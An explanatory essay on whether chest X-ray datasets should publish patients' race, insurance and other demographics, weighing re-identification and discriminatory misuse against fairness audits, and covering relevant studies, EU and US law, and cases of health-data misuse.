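A model can learn to find a collapsed lung from X-rays and diagnoses alone, without data on patients' race or insurer. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation should process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An unneeded field has no benefit and can do harm if the file leaks. The DICOM standard's basic profile removes age and sex by default.

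Each extra field also reduces the number of people a record could belong to, which is why knowing the sex, age band and view made it much easier to match X-rays to their reports.

The labels can also be misused. Someone can use images labelled with race or insurance type to train a model that infers these details about people who never disclosed them. *A Series of CXR-Based Deep Learning Models to Predict Future Healthcare Costs*, from the Center for Intelligent Imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, describes models that predict a patient's future healthcare costs from chest X-rays. A hospital might use such a prediction to plan care, and an insurer might use it to avoid expensive customers. Once a hospital has published the labels on an open server, it can't take them back.

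### The argument for keeping them

A model that finds 90% of collapsed lungs overall could be finding only 70% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 92% in everyone else. If nobody recorded who belongs to the group, only the overall figure can be calculated.

Researchers found several performance gaps between patient groups only because hospitals had kept demographic data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *CheXclusion* (2020) that chest X-ray models detected disease least well in Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid. They could examine these groups because the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance. A later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a newer type of model on five collections from different countries. The model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients,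 and its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

The fullest statement of this position is the set of 29 recommendations on health datasets from STANDING Together, an international project. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 194 people from 25 countries voted on draft recommendations in the first of three online rounds, and that 26 people settled the text at a meeting in Birmingham, England. The paper cites an American algorithm that used past healthcare spending as a measure of need. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system had spent less on them. Once researchers had found the error, the developers could choose a better measure.

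The recommendations ask dataset compilers to include characteristics linked to health outcomes, such as age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, where available. Patients should report these characteristics themselves where possible, and the documentation should give the share of entries marked "unknown" or "other". Developers should decide in advance which groups might be at risk, report the model's results for each group with the uncertainty, and then look for gaps in groups they hadn't anticipated, which they can't do with the images alone.

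STANDING Together also makes an exception for data that could identify or endanger people. The compiler should publish only totals for such data. Alderman and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation in countries where it can lead to prison or execution. But totals show only whether a group is in the dataset. To find out how well a model works for the group, an auditor has to know which images come from its members.

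### How small the groups become

Suppose a hospital publishes X-rays of 1,000 patients with their sex, one of nine age bands, one of six ethnic groups and one of three insurance types. These categories give 2 × 9 × 6 × 3 = 324 possible combinations, with an average of about three patients in each. If the hospital uses three age bands and leaves out insurance, there are 36 combinations, with an average of about 28 patients in each.

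Averages understate the risk for minorities. The table covers an ethnic group that makes up 3% of the patients, assuming its members are equally likely to have any of the combinations possible for them.

| | Nine age bands, with insurance | Three age bands, no insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations in the whole dataset | 324 | 36 |
| Average patients per combination | 3 | 28 |
| Patients in the ethnic group | 30 | 30 |
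| Combinations open to the group | 54 | 6 |
| Group members who are alone in theirs | about 17 | fewer than 1 |

So more than half of the minority patients would have a combination that nobody else in the dataset shares. A neighbour who knew that one of these patients was in the dataset could find her X-ray and read her diagnoses. Real patients cluster in some age bands and insurance types, so some minority patients would share their combination with many others, while some would be more isolated than in the table.

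The neighbour has to know that she is in the dataset. If the hospital serves a city of a million people with the same demographic mix, about 560 residents would share her combination, and a stranger couldn't tell which of them the X-ray showed. The risk is greatest where membership is easy to guess, as in a clinical trial that colleagues know about or a small town's only hospital.

A demographic combination shared by several patients can also reveal a patient's diagnosis. If three women share a combination and all three have tuberculosis, a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the dataset learns her diagnosis without knowing which X-ray is hers. A group of 28 patients is much less likely to all have the same diagnosis than a group of three.

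### How many patients an audit needs

An audit usually starts with sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the model catches. Suppose a group has 50 patients with the disease and the model catches 45 of them, or 90%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points either way, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 82% to 98%. The difference between two such groups is uncertain by about 12 points. A model that really caught 90% of cases in one group and 80% in the other would often pass the test. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 384 diseased patients in each group.

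The hospital with 1,000 patients falls far short of this. If one patient in ten has the disease, the ethnic group of 30 contains about three cases. Fifty cases would require 500 patients from that group, which means a dataset of about 16,700. A dataset that large would also have about nine group members per combination in the detailed version, instead of fewer than one. Detailed demographic data in a small public dataset therefore put people at risk of being identified while giving an auditor almost no information about how well the model works for them.

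Even large image collections can be too small to reliably detect differences in a model's performance between racial groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested chest X-ray models on 11,179 patients from MIMIC-CXR. For a typical model, AUROC (where 50% is guessing) had to differ by about 8 points between the racial groups with the best and worst results before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

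In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that cleans up noisy scans makes diagnostic models less fair. Their brain MRI collection didn't include race, but their X-ray collection did. Across 36 combinations of disease and software in the X-rays, they found 8 significant changes in the gap between the sexes, 12 in the gap between age groups and none in the gap between races. Some changes for race became significant when they left out the smallest groups, whose uncertain results had hidden them.

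Merging groups gives an auditor more cases but can hide a gap in a model's performance between them. If a model catches 60% of cases in patients under 30 and 90% in those aged 30 to 49, and a fifth of the cases are in the younger group, it catches 84% in the merged group.

### The picture still shows the group

Models can predict a patient's race from medical images even when it has been deleted from the file. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. On images from other sources, the models reached an AUROC of 91–99% for X-rays, 87–96% for chest CT and 81% for mammograms. Radiologists generally assume that people can't identify race by looking at these images.

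The team tried to find out how the models were predicting race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of only 55%, diagnoses alone reached at most 61%, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 65%. The X-ray models still worked after the researchers removed the information about bone density, and in most cases a ninth of the picture was enough for nearly the same result. Even with images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, the models did better than guessing. A hospital therefore can't hide race by covering one part of the X-ray.

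Race is harder to predict from some other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one hospital, but predicted race poorly, and worse still at other hospitals. The researchers concluded that the models were using other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

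Models can also partly predict a patient's insurance type from a chest X-ray. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, used 41,571 X-rays from Boston and 10,220 from Stanford. All were frontal views labelled as having no finding. The patients were all under 65, because nearly all older Americans have public insurance. The task was to distinguish private insurance from Medicaid or Medicare. The best models reached 67% in Boston and 68% at Stanford, and the Boston figure rose to 70% in the version published in July 2026. The signal was spread across the image, with slightly more of it in the upper two-thirds.

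Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up traces of equipment, clinics or routes into care. Age is an alternative explanation. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reported models that predicted insurance with an AUROC of 70%, and age alone did equally well. Chen and colleagues removed much of this effect by excluding patients over 65. Their prediction from age, race and sex without images reached only 59%, but it used three broad age bands, and a model given the X-ray may estimate age more precisely. People under 65 can usually get Medicare only through a long-term disability or kidney failure, so some of the "normal" X-rays may also have shown signs of chronic illness.

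An AUROC of 70% is too low to establish a person's insurance. The race models are much better, but they would still often be wrong when they assigned patients to a small group. A model with an AUROC of roughly 95% might correctly classify 88% of a group's members and 88% of everyone else. If the group makes up 3% of the patients, fewer than one in five of those the model assigns to it will belong to it.

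An auditor who relied on such guesses would have the same trouble. A real gap of 20 points in sensitivity would appear to be about 4, because most of the people counted as group members would be from other groups. Deleting the field therefore deprives auditors of accurate data, while anyone willing to train a model can still infer a rough version.

### Do diagnostic models use what they can see?

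A model that can work out a patient's race might not use it to diagnose pneumonia. If it does, race could act as a shortcut, a pattern that improves predictions on the training data but has no medical basis.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found signs that models use age, sex and race as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and measured how easily they could predict these characteristics from each model's internal numbers. Models that encoded the characteristics more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models trained to recognise healthy X-rays, and 0.71 for race in models trained to find fluid around the lungs. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

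Training methods designed to remove shortcuts closed many of these gaps on images from the same hospital, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic group, models that were fairer on images from the original hospital tended to be less fair on images from elsewhere. A hospital that buys a model therefore needs demographic data on its own patients to check the model's fairness, whatever the developer found.

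A correlation across models doesn't prove that any model relies on race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for such reliance more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from the same hospital. They took the embeddings, the lists of numbers that an image model produces, and subtracted the part that a simple formula could use to predict a given characteristic. Then they retrained the disease classifier and measured how much worse it became.

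| Characteristic | How well the embeddings predict it (AUROC) | Loss in disease detection after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2% | under 0.1 points |
| Race (Black or white) | 83% | 0.15 points |
| Heart failure | 77.4% | 1.8 points |

The models could easily identify sex and race but hardly used them. They relied more on heart failure, which is strongly associated with several of the findings they were meant to detect. Removing heart failure, an irregular heart rhythm and age together lowered AUROC by 2.6 points and didn't narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups. The gap between races averaged 6.9 points, at least 30 times the drop from removing race, and Kim and colleagues link it to differences in how common each finding was in each group. Their method removes only what a simple formula can detect, and a more flexible program could still recover race with an AUROC of 91%.

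Chance may explain much of that 6.9-point gap. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models on the same Boston collection and found a typical difference of 6.0 points between the racial groups with the best and worst results. They calculated that 4.6 points would appear even if the models worked equally well for everyone. None of the models showed a significant difference in AUROC between races.

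False alarms did differ between groups. Each model gives an image a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold, which is the same for every patient. If one group's scores are higher overall, the model may flag more of that group's healthy patients, even if it ranks the group's sick and healthy patients as well as it does in other groups. In Boston, the false alarm rate differed significantly between races in 107 of the 117 models, typically by 12 per 100 images without the finding. At Stanford it differed significantly in 54 models, typically by 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease.

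*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, by Glocker and colleagues, had shown the same pattern in a single model. If the problem is the threshold, a hospital may be able to fix it without retraining the model, but it must know which group each test patient belongs to.

Looking at one attribute alone can also mislead an auditor. In the combined data from both hospitals, one model wrongly flagged a collapsed lung in 34 of 100 images of Asian patients and in 11 of 100 images of Hispanic patients. But every Hispanic patient in the test came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap.

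Insurance type and age are also linked. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the images of people with Medicare, but 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within each hospital, AUROC differed significantly between insurance types in 59 of the 117 models. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients in the same age band, they found no significant differences in any model, though they could have missed a gap of up to about 11 points. If the dataset had included insurance but not age, the results would have pointed the developers towards the wrong cause.

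### Does erasing demographic information protect patients?

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether a model that encodes a patient's race, sex and age also makes that patient easier to detect in its training data, and found that the two problems were separate. If the two were linked, erasing the demographic information would improve both privacy and fairness.

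They sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public collections, Stanford's CheXpert and the US government's ChestX-ray14. They fed the X-rays through existing, unchanged image models and trained only a "head", the small final part that turns an embedding into diagnoses. Some heads were linear formulas and others were small neural networks. For each setting, they used a method of Knolle and colleagues to train 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. They kept the remaining patients for choosing thresholds and testing.

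They then measured three things:

- **Encoding**: how confidently a simple program could read a patient's sex, race or age group from the embedding.
- **Leakage**: how well a membership inference attack could tell the 100 heads trained on a patient from the 100 that weren't.
- **Fairness**: how much more often the head called sick patients in one group healthy than those in the largest group.

On the Stanford images, the embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model specialised in chest X-rays, predicted sex almost perfectly, age group with an AUROC of 90% and race with 78%. But patients whose demographics were easier to predict were no easier to identify as members of the training set. Askari and Golnari tested 72 combinations of characteristic, image model, head and random starting point on the Stanford data, and the correlation between the two was never further from zero than 0.035. They required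 the whole margin of error to lie within 0.1 of zero, rather than treating the lack of a significant result as proof, and all 72 combinations passed.

On ChestX-ray14, 22 of 28 combinations passed. The six failures all involved age and fully trained neural networks. In those cases, the patients whose age was easier to read were slightly harder to detect.

Leakage depended instead on the head's size and training time. The table shows results for RAD-DINO on the Stanford images. An epoch is roughly one pass through the training data.

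| Head | Disease detection (AUROC) | Attack (AUROC) | Patients the attack detects with an AUROC of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, 30 epochs | 77.9% | 69.4% | 1.4% |
| Network with 8 units, 30 epochs | 66.5% | 55.2% | 0.0% |
| Network with 64 units, 30 epochs | 76.5% | 68.9% | 1.0% |
| Network with 512 units, 5 epochs | 77.0% | 69.4% | 2.9% |
| Network with 512 units, 30 epochs | 77.0% | 90.7% | 59.3% |

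The last two rows show the same network with the same accuracy, but training for 25 more epochs raised the share of patients exposed from about 3% to more than half. However, stopping earlier lowered AUROC by about 2 points for another image model on ChestX-ray14. Patients with several findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data were also easier to detect, though these features explained less than half of the variation.

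Askari and Golnari then altered the embeddings with a method called LEACE so that a simple formula could no longer reliably predict sex, race or age group from them. This hardly changed the leakage, with the attack's AUROC going from 90.7% to 91.3% for the large network on RAD-DINO and from 69.4% to 69.5% for the linear head.

Erasure did change fairness, particularly for age. With the image model BiomedCLIP, patients under 40 were wrongly called healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points more often after it. With RAD-DINO, this gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Patients aged 80 and over were wrongly called healthy 2.7 points less often than the largest age group with BiomedCLIP before erasure, but 3.5 points more often after it. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but that change could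 be due to chance. Erasure also lowered the AUROC for disease detection by 1 or 2 points.

The study is consistent with the finding that membership risk is higher for under-represented groups. Askari and Golnari allowed for group size in their analysis, so their result means that readable demographics add no risk beyond that associated with group size and the patient's other unusual features. They tested only small heads on unchanged image models, and retraining the whole model might give a different result. The erasure was also incomplete, since a more flexible program could still read sex from the altered RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 99.4%.

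LEACE offers little support for dropping the demographic data from the dataset, because it needs each patient's sex, race and age group to determine what to erase. Measuring the gaps between groups requires the same data.

### What the law allows

American law mostly leaves the decision to hospitals. Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, which lists 18 identifiers to remove, a hospital can publish sex, race, insurance type and any age up to 89. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone, which would be hard to claim about a record staff knew was unique.

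The EU's GDPR treats race differently from age, sex and income. Racial or ethnic origin, like health, is a special category of data, which nobody may process without a specific exception, such as explicit consent or research under conditions set by law. Age, sex and income need only an ordinary legal basis. Data minimisation doesn't forbid any of these fields, but it limits a team to the data necessary for its purpose. A team will struggle to justify recording ethnicity if its only stated purpose is to train a model, but it has a good reason if it also plans to test the model on each ethnic group.

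Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many medical ones, to examine their data for biases. As an exception, Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, allowed them to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to restrict access to the data and record why they needed it.

The 2026 amendments put the permission in a new Article 4a, which keeps the earlier conditions on trying other data first, not sharing the data and deleting them afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems to the providers and users of AI systems in general.

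The exception covers only a developer's own bias checks, so it does not allow a hospital to publish ethnicity alongside its images. The ban on sharing the data makes it difficult to give them to an independent auditor. Developers must also delete the data, which is awkward if they update a model every year, because the next version may have a new bias and they would need to obtain the data again to check for it.

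The exception also doesn't help when nobody collected the data. Of the six chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only the Boston and Stanford ones record race. Those without it include the Spanish collection and the two Vietnamese ones.

### Ways to keep the data without publishing everything

Sex and a broad age band can usually stay with the images, because a model can infer both from an X-ray anyway and doctors need them to interpret it. The case for publishing race and insurance type (a proxy for income) is weaker. They divide patients into many small groups, which makes individuals easier to identify. Guesses from the image can be wrong, so removing the recorded values from the public file does withhold information from an attacker. Auditors still need these values, and there are several ways to give them access.

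**Coarser data** are the simplest option. A hospital can test a model internally before choosing age bands, to avoid merging groups for which the model performs differently. It can also replace a personal detail with a local average. *Looking Beyond What You See* (2024) joined Boston X-rays to county figures for income and the share of people without health insurance, then classed each figure as high or low. These labels reveal much less than a patient's own insurer or income, but they count a wealthy patient in a poor county as poor. Such errors make any real gap between groups look smaller, as do errors in guessing race from the image.

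**Separate custody** means keeping the demographic data in a different file from the images, with a patient code to connect them. The Boston collection partly works this way. Knolle and colleagues note in their Nature paper, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, that some of its demographic data was released separately and that researchers can match it to the images by patient identifier. Kim and colleagues did this matching for 60,518 patients. Someone who only wants to train a model doesn't need to download the demographic file. The protection is limited if the same person can get both files by signing similar agreements, so it would be stronger if the hospital kept the demographic file and released it only for approved audits.

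**An audit inside a secure processing environment** goes further, because the auditor never takes the demographic data away. The developer submits the model, and the operator runs it on images with full demographic data and releases only the results for each group. The operator can withhold results for groups with fewer than, say, ten cases, and little is lost because such results are too uncertain to be useful. This also reduces the difficulty with EU law, since the developer never holds anyone's ethnicity, though the hospital still needs its own legal basis for the test.

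The operator also has to check whether comparing results could reveal information about a patient. Suppose one table shows the model caught 47 of 52 cases among women under 50, and a second table, which leaves out women from one small ethnic group, shows 46 of 51. Anyone who knows the hospital had only one female patient under 50 from that group can tell that she had the disease. STANDING Together's advice to search for unexpected gaps makes such disclosures harder to prevent, because a thorough search means requesting results for many overlapping groups.

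Hospitals could also combine their audits to reach enough cases. Five hospitals with 12, 8, 15, 9 and 11 cases in a group have 55 in total, enough for the margin of 8 points. Each could count the cases the model caught, and secure aggregation, which hides individual hospitals' updates in federated learning, would reveal only the total. A problem at just one hospital would not show in the total, so each would still need to check its own figures, however uncertain.

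## Would the rules stop a discriminatory use of a diagnostic model?

An insurer could use a diagnostic model to turn sick people away even if an audit showed that it worked equally well for every group. This would be a discriminatory secondary use, meaning a use of health data, or of a model trained on them, that puts people at a disadvantage because of their health or a characteristic such as ethnicity. An insurer might also raise someone's premium because a model predicts emphysema. An employer might X-ray job applicants and reject those with signs of heart disease. An immigration authority that takes chest X-rays to check for tuberculosis might run a second model on them to infer ethnicity.

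The prediction itself may be harmless. In the consultation on Andacheh and colleagues' guideline, some respondents pointed out that hospitals also look for high-risk patients to offer them better care.

### Documented cases

*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) describes the clearest documented case. A small group used data including MRI brain scans, DNA and test results from two studies of American children to argue that white people are innately more intelligent. The group produced at least 16 papers, which mainstream geneticists reject. One of them ranked children by self-reported ethnic group, the same kind of label an auditor needs to test a model for fairness.

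The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to the data and accepts applications only from senior researchers at recognised institutions. A management professor at Cleveland State University applied, saying he was studying differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. A collaborator had told him by email that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing races. The professor denies misleading the NIH.

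UK Biobank, a research database on half a million volunteers, gave insurance consultancies and technology firms access to its data several times between 2020 and 2023. Das reports in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* that the firms were building tools to help insurers predict chronic disease, and that UK Biobank had pledged not to share the data with insurance companies. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said it was "factually wrong and damaging" to suggest that participants had been kept in the dark, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*.

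Collins also argued that the data were de-identified, that participants had agreed to commercial research and that the projects were in the public interest. Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data*, reply that de-identification does nothing to protect the people insurers will later assess, most of whom never took part. They add that UK Biobank once described approval of a tobacco company's application as virtually impossible, so it had been willing to consider applicants' motives. There is good evidence that the data were shared and for what purpose, but the unequal access to insurance that Metcalf and Sadowski expect is still a prediction.

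UK Biobank rejects a Guardian report that a far-right network had access to its data, and says it never approved any of the people named.

None of these cases involved a diagnostic model assessing one person's scan. The insurer, employer and immigration authority described at the start are examples of what people fear, so examining the rules requires working through an invented case.

### An insurer adapts a hospital model

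Suppose in 2031 five European hospitals get a permit under the European Health Data Space to train a model that detects diseases on chest X-rays. They follow the permit, pass the output check and publish the model's weights under a licence that forbids use in insurance. A health insurer downloads the model and replaces its final layer. It trains the new layer on the X-rays of 20,000 past claimants and what each cost the insurer over the next three years. Anna Keller, aged 52, then applies for a private policy. The adapted model predicts high costs from her X-ray, and the insurer doubles her premium.

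The table shows who could step in at each point, and what would happen if the same events took place in the United States.

| Point of control | Who would notice | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data permit | The access body, if it audited the hospitals | The access body can revoke the permit, exclude the user for up to five years and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | No permit needed for de-identified images |
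| Licence | The hospitals, if someone told them | The hospitals can sue | The hospitals can sue |
| Release of the weights | Researchers testing the model for leaks | The data protection authority can order deletion and fine the hospitals up to €20 million or 4%, if the model contains personal data | Usually nobody can act if the images met HIPAA's standard |
| Use of Anna's X-ray | Anna, if she asked | The data protection authority can fine the insurer up to €20 million or 4% | The federal health department can fine a health insurer, but HIPAA does not cover life insurers |
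| Price or refusal | A supervisor that examined the pricing model | AI Act authorities can fine the insurer up to €15 million or 3%, and national insurance or equality law may also apply | Federal and state regulators can act against health insurers, and state regulators against life insurers |

The permit rules would probably not apply to the insurer. Under the text reproduced by EU Monitor, the heaviest fines are for "health data users" who use permit data for a forbidden purpose. The insurer never had that data, only a downloaded model and its own customers' X-rays. The regulation may even encourage the model's release, because it obliges users to publish their results in anonymous form, and the hospitals could argue that the model's weights are a result.

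The rules would apply if the insurer had used the hospitals as a front to get the data. Even then, an exclusion might be easy to avoid. TEHDAS2's *D4.1 Guideline on fees and penalties* (2026) says that exclusions don't apply across the EU unless countries agree to recognise each other's decisions. Other countries' access bodies would see the exclusion in a shared IT system and have to decide for themselves whether to recognise it. The Commission's guidelines on enforcement are due by March 2032, three years after the first permits.

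The insurer could avoid accepting the licence by hiring a contractor to download the model, adapt it and hand over the new version. The hospitals could sue the contractor if they found out. Copyright can bind people who never signed anything, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights. Anna has no claim under the licence.

The GDPR doesn't cover an anonymous model, so by protecting their patients better, the hospitals reduce the control that data protection law gives anyone over the model after its release. If someone later finds that the model leaks patient data, an authority can order the hospitals to delete it, but the insurer and everyone else who downloaded it may still have copies.

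The GDPR applies to Anna's own X-ray, whatever model the insurer uses. The insurer needs a specific legal ground for using her health data and must tell her why it wants the data. It would struggle to justify training a pricing model on X-rays that past claimants had sent in to get their bills paid. Consent is a weak safeguard, because an applicant who needs cover may sign whatever the insurer asks her to. European regulators can treat such consent as invalid, but national insurance law may give the insurer another legal ground. In the United States, a life insurer can usually ask an applicant to authorise the release of her records and decline her if she refuses.

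The last control is the law on pricing. The AI Act would make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system, but it would not forbid the higher price. EU equality law bans race and sex discrimination in insurance, but its rules on age and disability cover only work. An employer who rejected Anna for a predicted disability would therefore face a clearer ban than the insurer. US law would protect Anna from the higher price in an individual health plan, but generally not in life insurance if the insurer's statistics supported it. A 2021 Colorado law bans insurance algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics, but its list does not include illness as such.

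An authority that inferred ethnicity from X-rays might break the AI Act's ban on sorting people by race from biometric data. The penalty would depend on the country, because member states decide how far to fine public bodies. They also decide this under the European Health Data Space rules.

The insurer could also adapt a chest X-ray model that is already public, such as BioViL-T, without involving the hospitals. The permits, contracts and output checks in this case would then have no effect. Only the rules on Anna's X-ray and on the insurer's decision would still apply, and enforcing them depends on someone finding out that a model set the price.

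### How misuse has come to light

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff then found three listings that appeared to offer participants' de-identified records, according to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). One advertised data on all 500,000 participants. The institutions said that in two of the cases, people outside the approved project had used a colleague's login. The contract forbade them to export the data, but no software or person checked what users downloaded. UK Biobank's tools for detecting exposed data did not raise an alert.

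Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and it banned the investigators and institutions involved. The UK's data protection regulator is looking into whether a third party committed a crime. According to the report, much of its account rests on what the institutions said, which UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify.

The American record is similar. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that NIH identified violations of its genomic data rules through researchers' progress reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers. The violations included research outside the approved project, for-profit research where the terms prohibited it, and access by unapproved people. GAO found that NIH had no procedures for comprehensively monitoring whether researchers follow the security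 rules. The news site MeriTalk reports 40 confirmed violations between 2018 and 2024, 36 of them involving restricted data.

McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007, while NIH approved more than 92,000 access requests over the same period. That is about one incident for every 1,460 approvals. The count includes only incidents that became known, so the true rate may be higher.

The case of the children's brain data shows how little a penalty can achieve once copies exist. A researcher noticed posts about race on social media and told the study's leaders, according to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*. NIH had already ordered the professor to stop work on one dataset in 2019, but about a year later, with that investigation still open, it approved his request for the other. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever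 imposed, and his university dismissed him the following year. He said he had destroyed the data but could not say for certain whether a collaborator had made a copy. In 2024 his former collaborators published a book that mentions the ABCD Study about 200 times.

The study's leaders decided not to tell the families, fearing that it would upset them and draw attention to the papers. The families, who had most reason to complain, therefore learned of the misuse from a newspaper. However, one rule did work in Britain, where authorities refused one member of the group and his colleagues access to the country's genetic data because they were "not bona fide researchers", as McIntire notes.

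### What European access bodies still have to work out

Andacheh and colleagues leave monitoring for misuse to further work. They suggest that each country could have a unit that audits users, either at random or systematically, and that access bodies could share risk ratings based on the results. They expect such checks to find mainly large or repeated violations, and warn that misuse may be discovered only after the harm is done.

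People in some countries have already got around restrictions with applications that met every formal requirement. Andacheh and colleagues mention studies of the causes of cancer that turned out to come from organisations linked to the tobacco industry. Other projects used the label "post-COVID" to get restricted data but had no real connection to COVID-19.

The guideline also doesn't specify how far officials must investigate an application, or whether they can demand an explanation of how the applicant's AI system works. The regulation doesn't specify how long monitoring should last, which matters because an insurer could adapt a model years after the permit has ended. TEHDAS2 says a complaint from an affected person can start an investigation, so Anna could write to the access body. But that body supervises the hospitals, not the insurer, and the hospitals have done nothing wrong.

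### Safeguards that do not depend on goodwill

If the hospitals kept the model on their own server instead of publishing the weights, the insurer could not retrain it, and the hospitals could close the insurer's account. The insurer could still send in applicants' X-rays, collect the findings and feed them into its own pricing formula. The hospitals would therefore need to check who each user is and accept only healthcare providers.

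The model's operator could use query logs to detect an insurer using a clinic's account. Volume alone would reveal little, because an insurer with 50,000 applicants a year would send only about 137 X-rays a day, which a hospital might also send. But fewer of the insurer's X-rays would show a finding, perhaps 10% compared with 45% at a typical hospital. A screening clinic's patients might be just as healthy, so the operator would have to ask the account holder about the X-rays before closing the account.

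Logs are useful only if someone reads them. UK Biobank began reviewing its platform's archived logs after the tip-off, and warned that they might be incomplete. Logins also need to be hard to share, for example because they require a physical security key. The logs should record the account, time and result but not the X-ray, or they would become another collection of patient images.

Before publishing a model, developers could test whether it helps others infer patients' ethnicity or predict their costs. Kim and colleagues found that chest X-ray models encode sex and race even when they hardly use them to detect disease, so a simple pass mark wouldn't work. It would be better to compare the new model with one that is already public. An independent tester would retrain both to predict, for example, future costs. If the new model scored an AUROC of 72% and the public one 71%, withholding the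 new one would protect almost nobody. If it scored 85%, the developer would have a good reason to keep it on a server instead of publishing it.

Someone should also be responsible for every later version. A public register could list who made each version, what it was adapted from and for what purpose. Insurance supervisors could refuse any pricing model without a complete entry. The insurer would then have to show where its model came from, which is much easier than expecting five hospitals to find out what someone else did with their weights. An insurer could lie, but supervisors can inspect its files and take away its licence.

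### The cost to independent checking

Restrictions also hinder people who look for faults in models. When UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April, it stopped running analyses and told 28,582 researchers it expected to reopen in early May. It was still closed when the committee reported on 1 June, and researchers had complained of missed or threatened thesis deadlines. The ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* page says a service for analysing its data in place, planned for spring 2026, slipped to the autumn because of a security review. If every developer kept its model behind a separate service, a researcher who wanted to compare 30 models might need 30 approvals, and developers could refuse access to their critics.

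Supporters of restrictions can reply that most fairness checks need only a model's answers on images whose diagnoses the auditor knows. Checks for leaked patient data work better with access to the model's weights, which auditors could use inside a secure processing environment. An outside body would have to approve auditors by a fixed deadline, and the developer could not have a veto. This would help people with a planned study, but not a student who downloads a model out of curiosity and finds a problem nobody was looking for.

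The reply is convincing for a model that predicts costs or ethnicity much better than public models do. It is weak for an ordinary diagnostic model similar to those already available, because restricting it would hinder auditors but hardly inconvenience an insurer.

### How to tell whether the rules work

From the early 2030s, European access bodies will have to publish a report every two years that includes their audits of users and the number and amount of fines. A low number of fines could mean that users obey the rules or that violations go undetected. The share of violations that auditors found before anyone complained would be more informative. In the UK Biobank case and the brain scan case, outsiders raised the alarm.

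Access bodies could also test themselves with fake applications. If researchers mixed 40 applications with a hidden insurance or marketing purpose into the normal workload and officials stopped 30, the detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Operators of a hosted model could similarly send in X-rays the way an insurer would and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

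The most direct test would be of insurers' decisions. Where the law forbids pricing on illness, a supervisor could submit 300 pairs of invented applicants who are identical except that one has an X-ray showing emphysema. If the two applicants in every pair were offered the same price, the supervisor could be fairly confident that the X-ray changes the price in no more than about 1% of such cases. The test would work whether the insurer had adapted the hospitals' model, downloaded another one or asked a doctor to read the X-rays.
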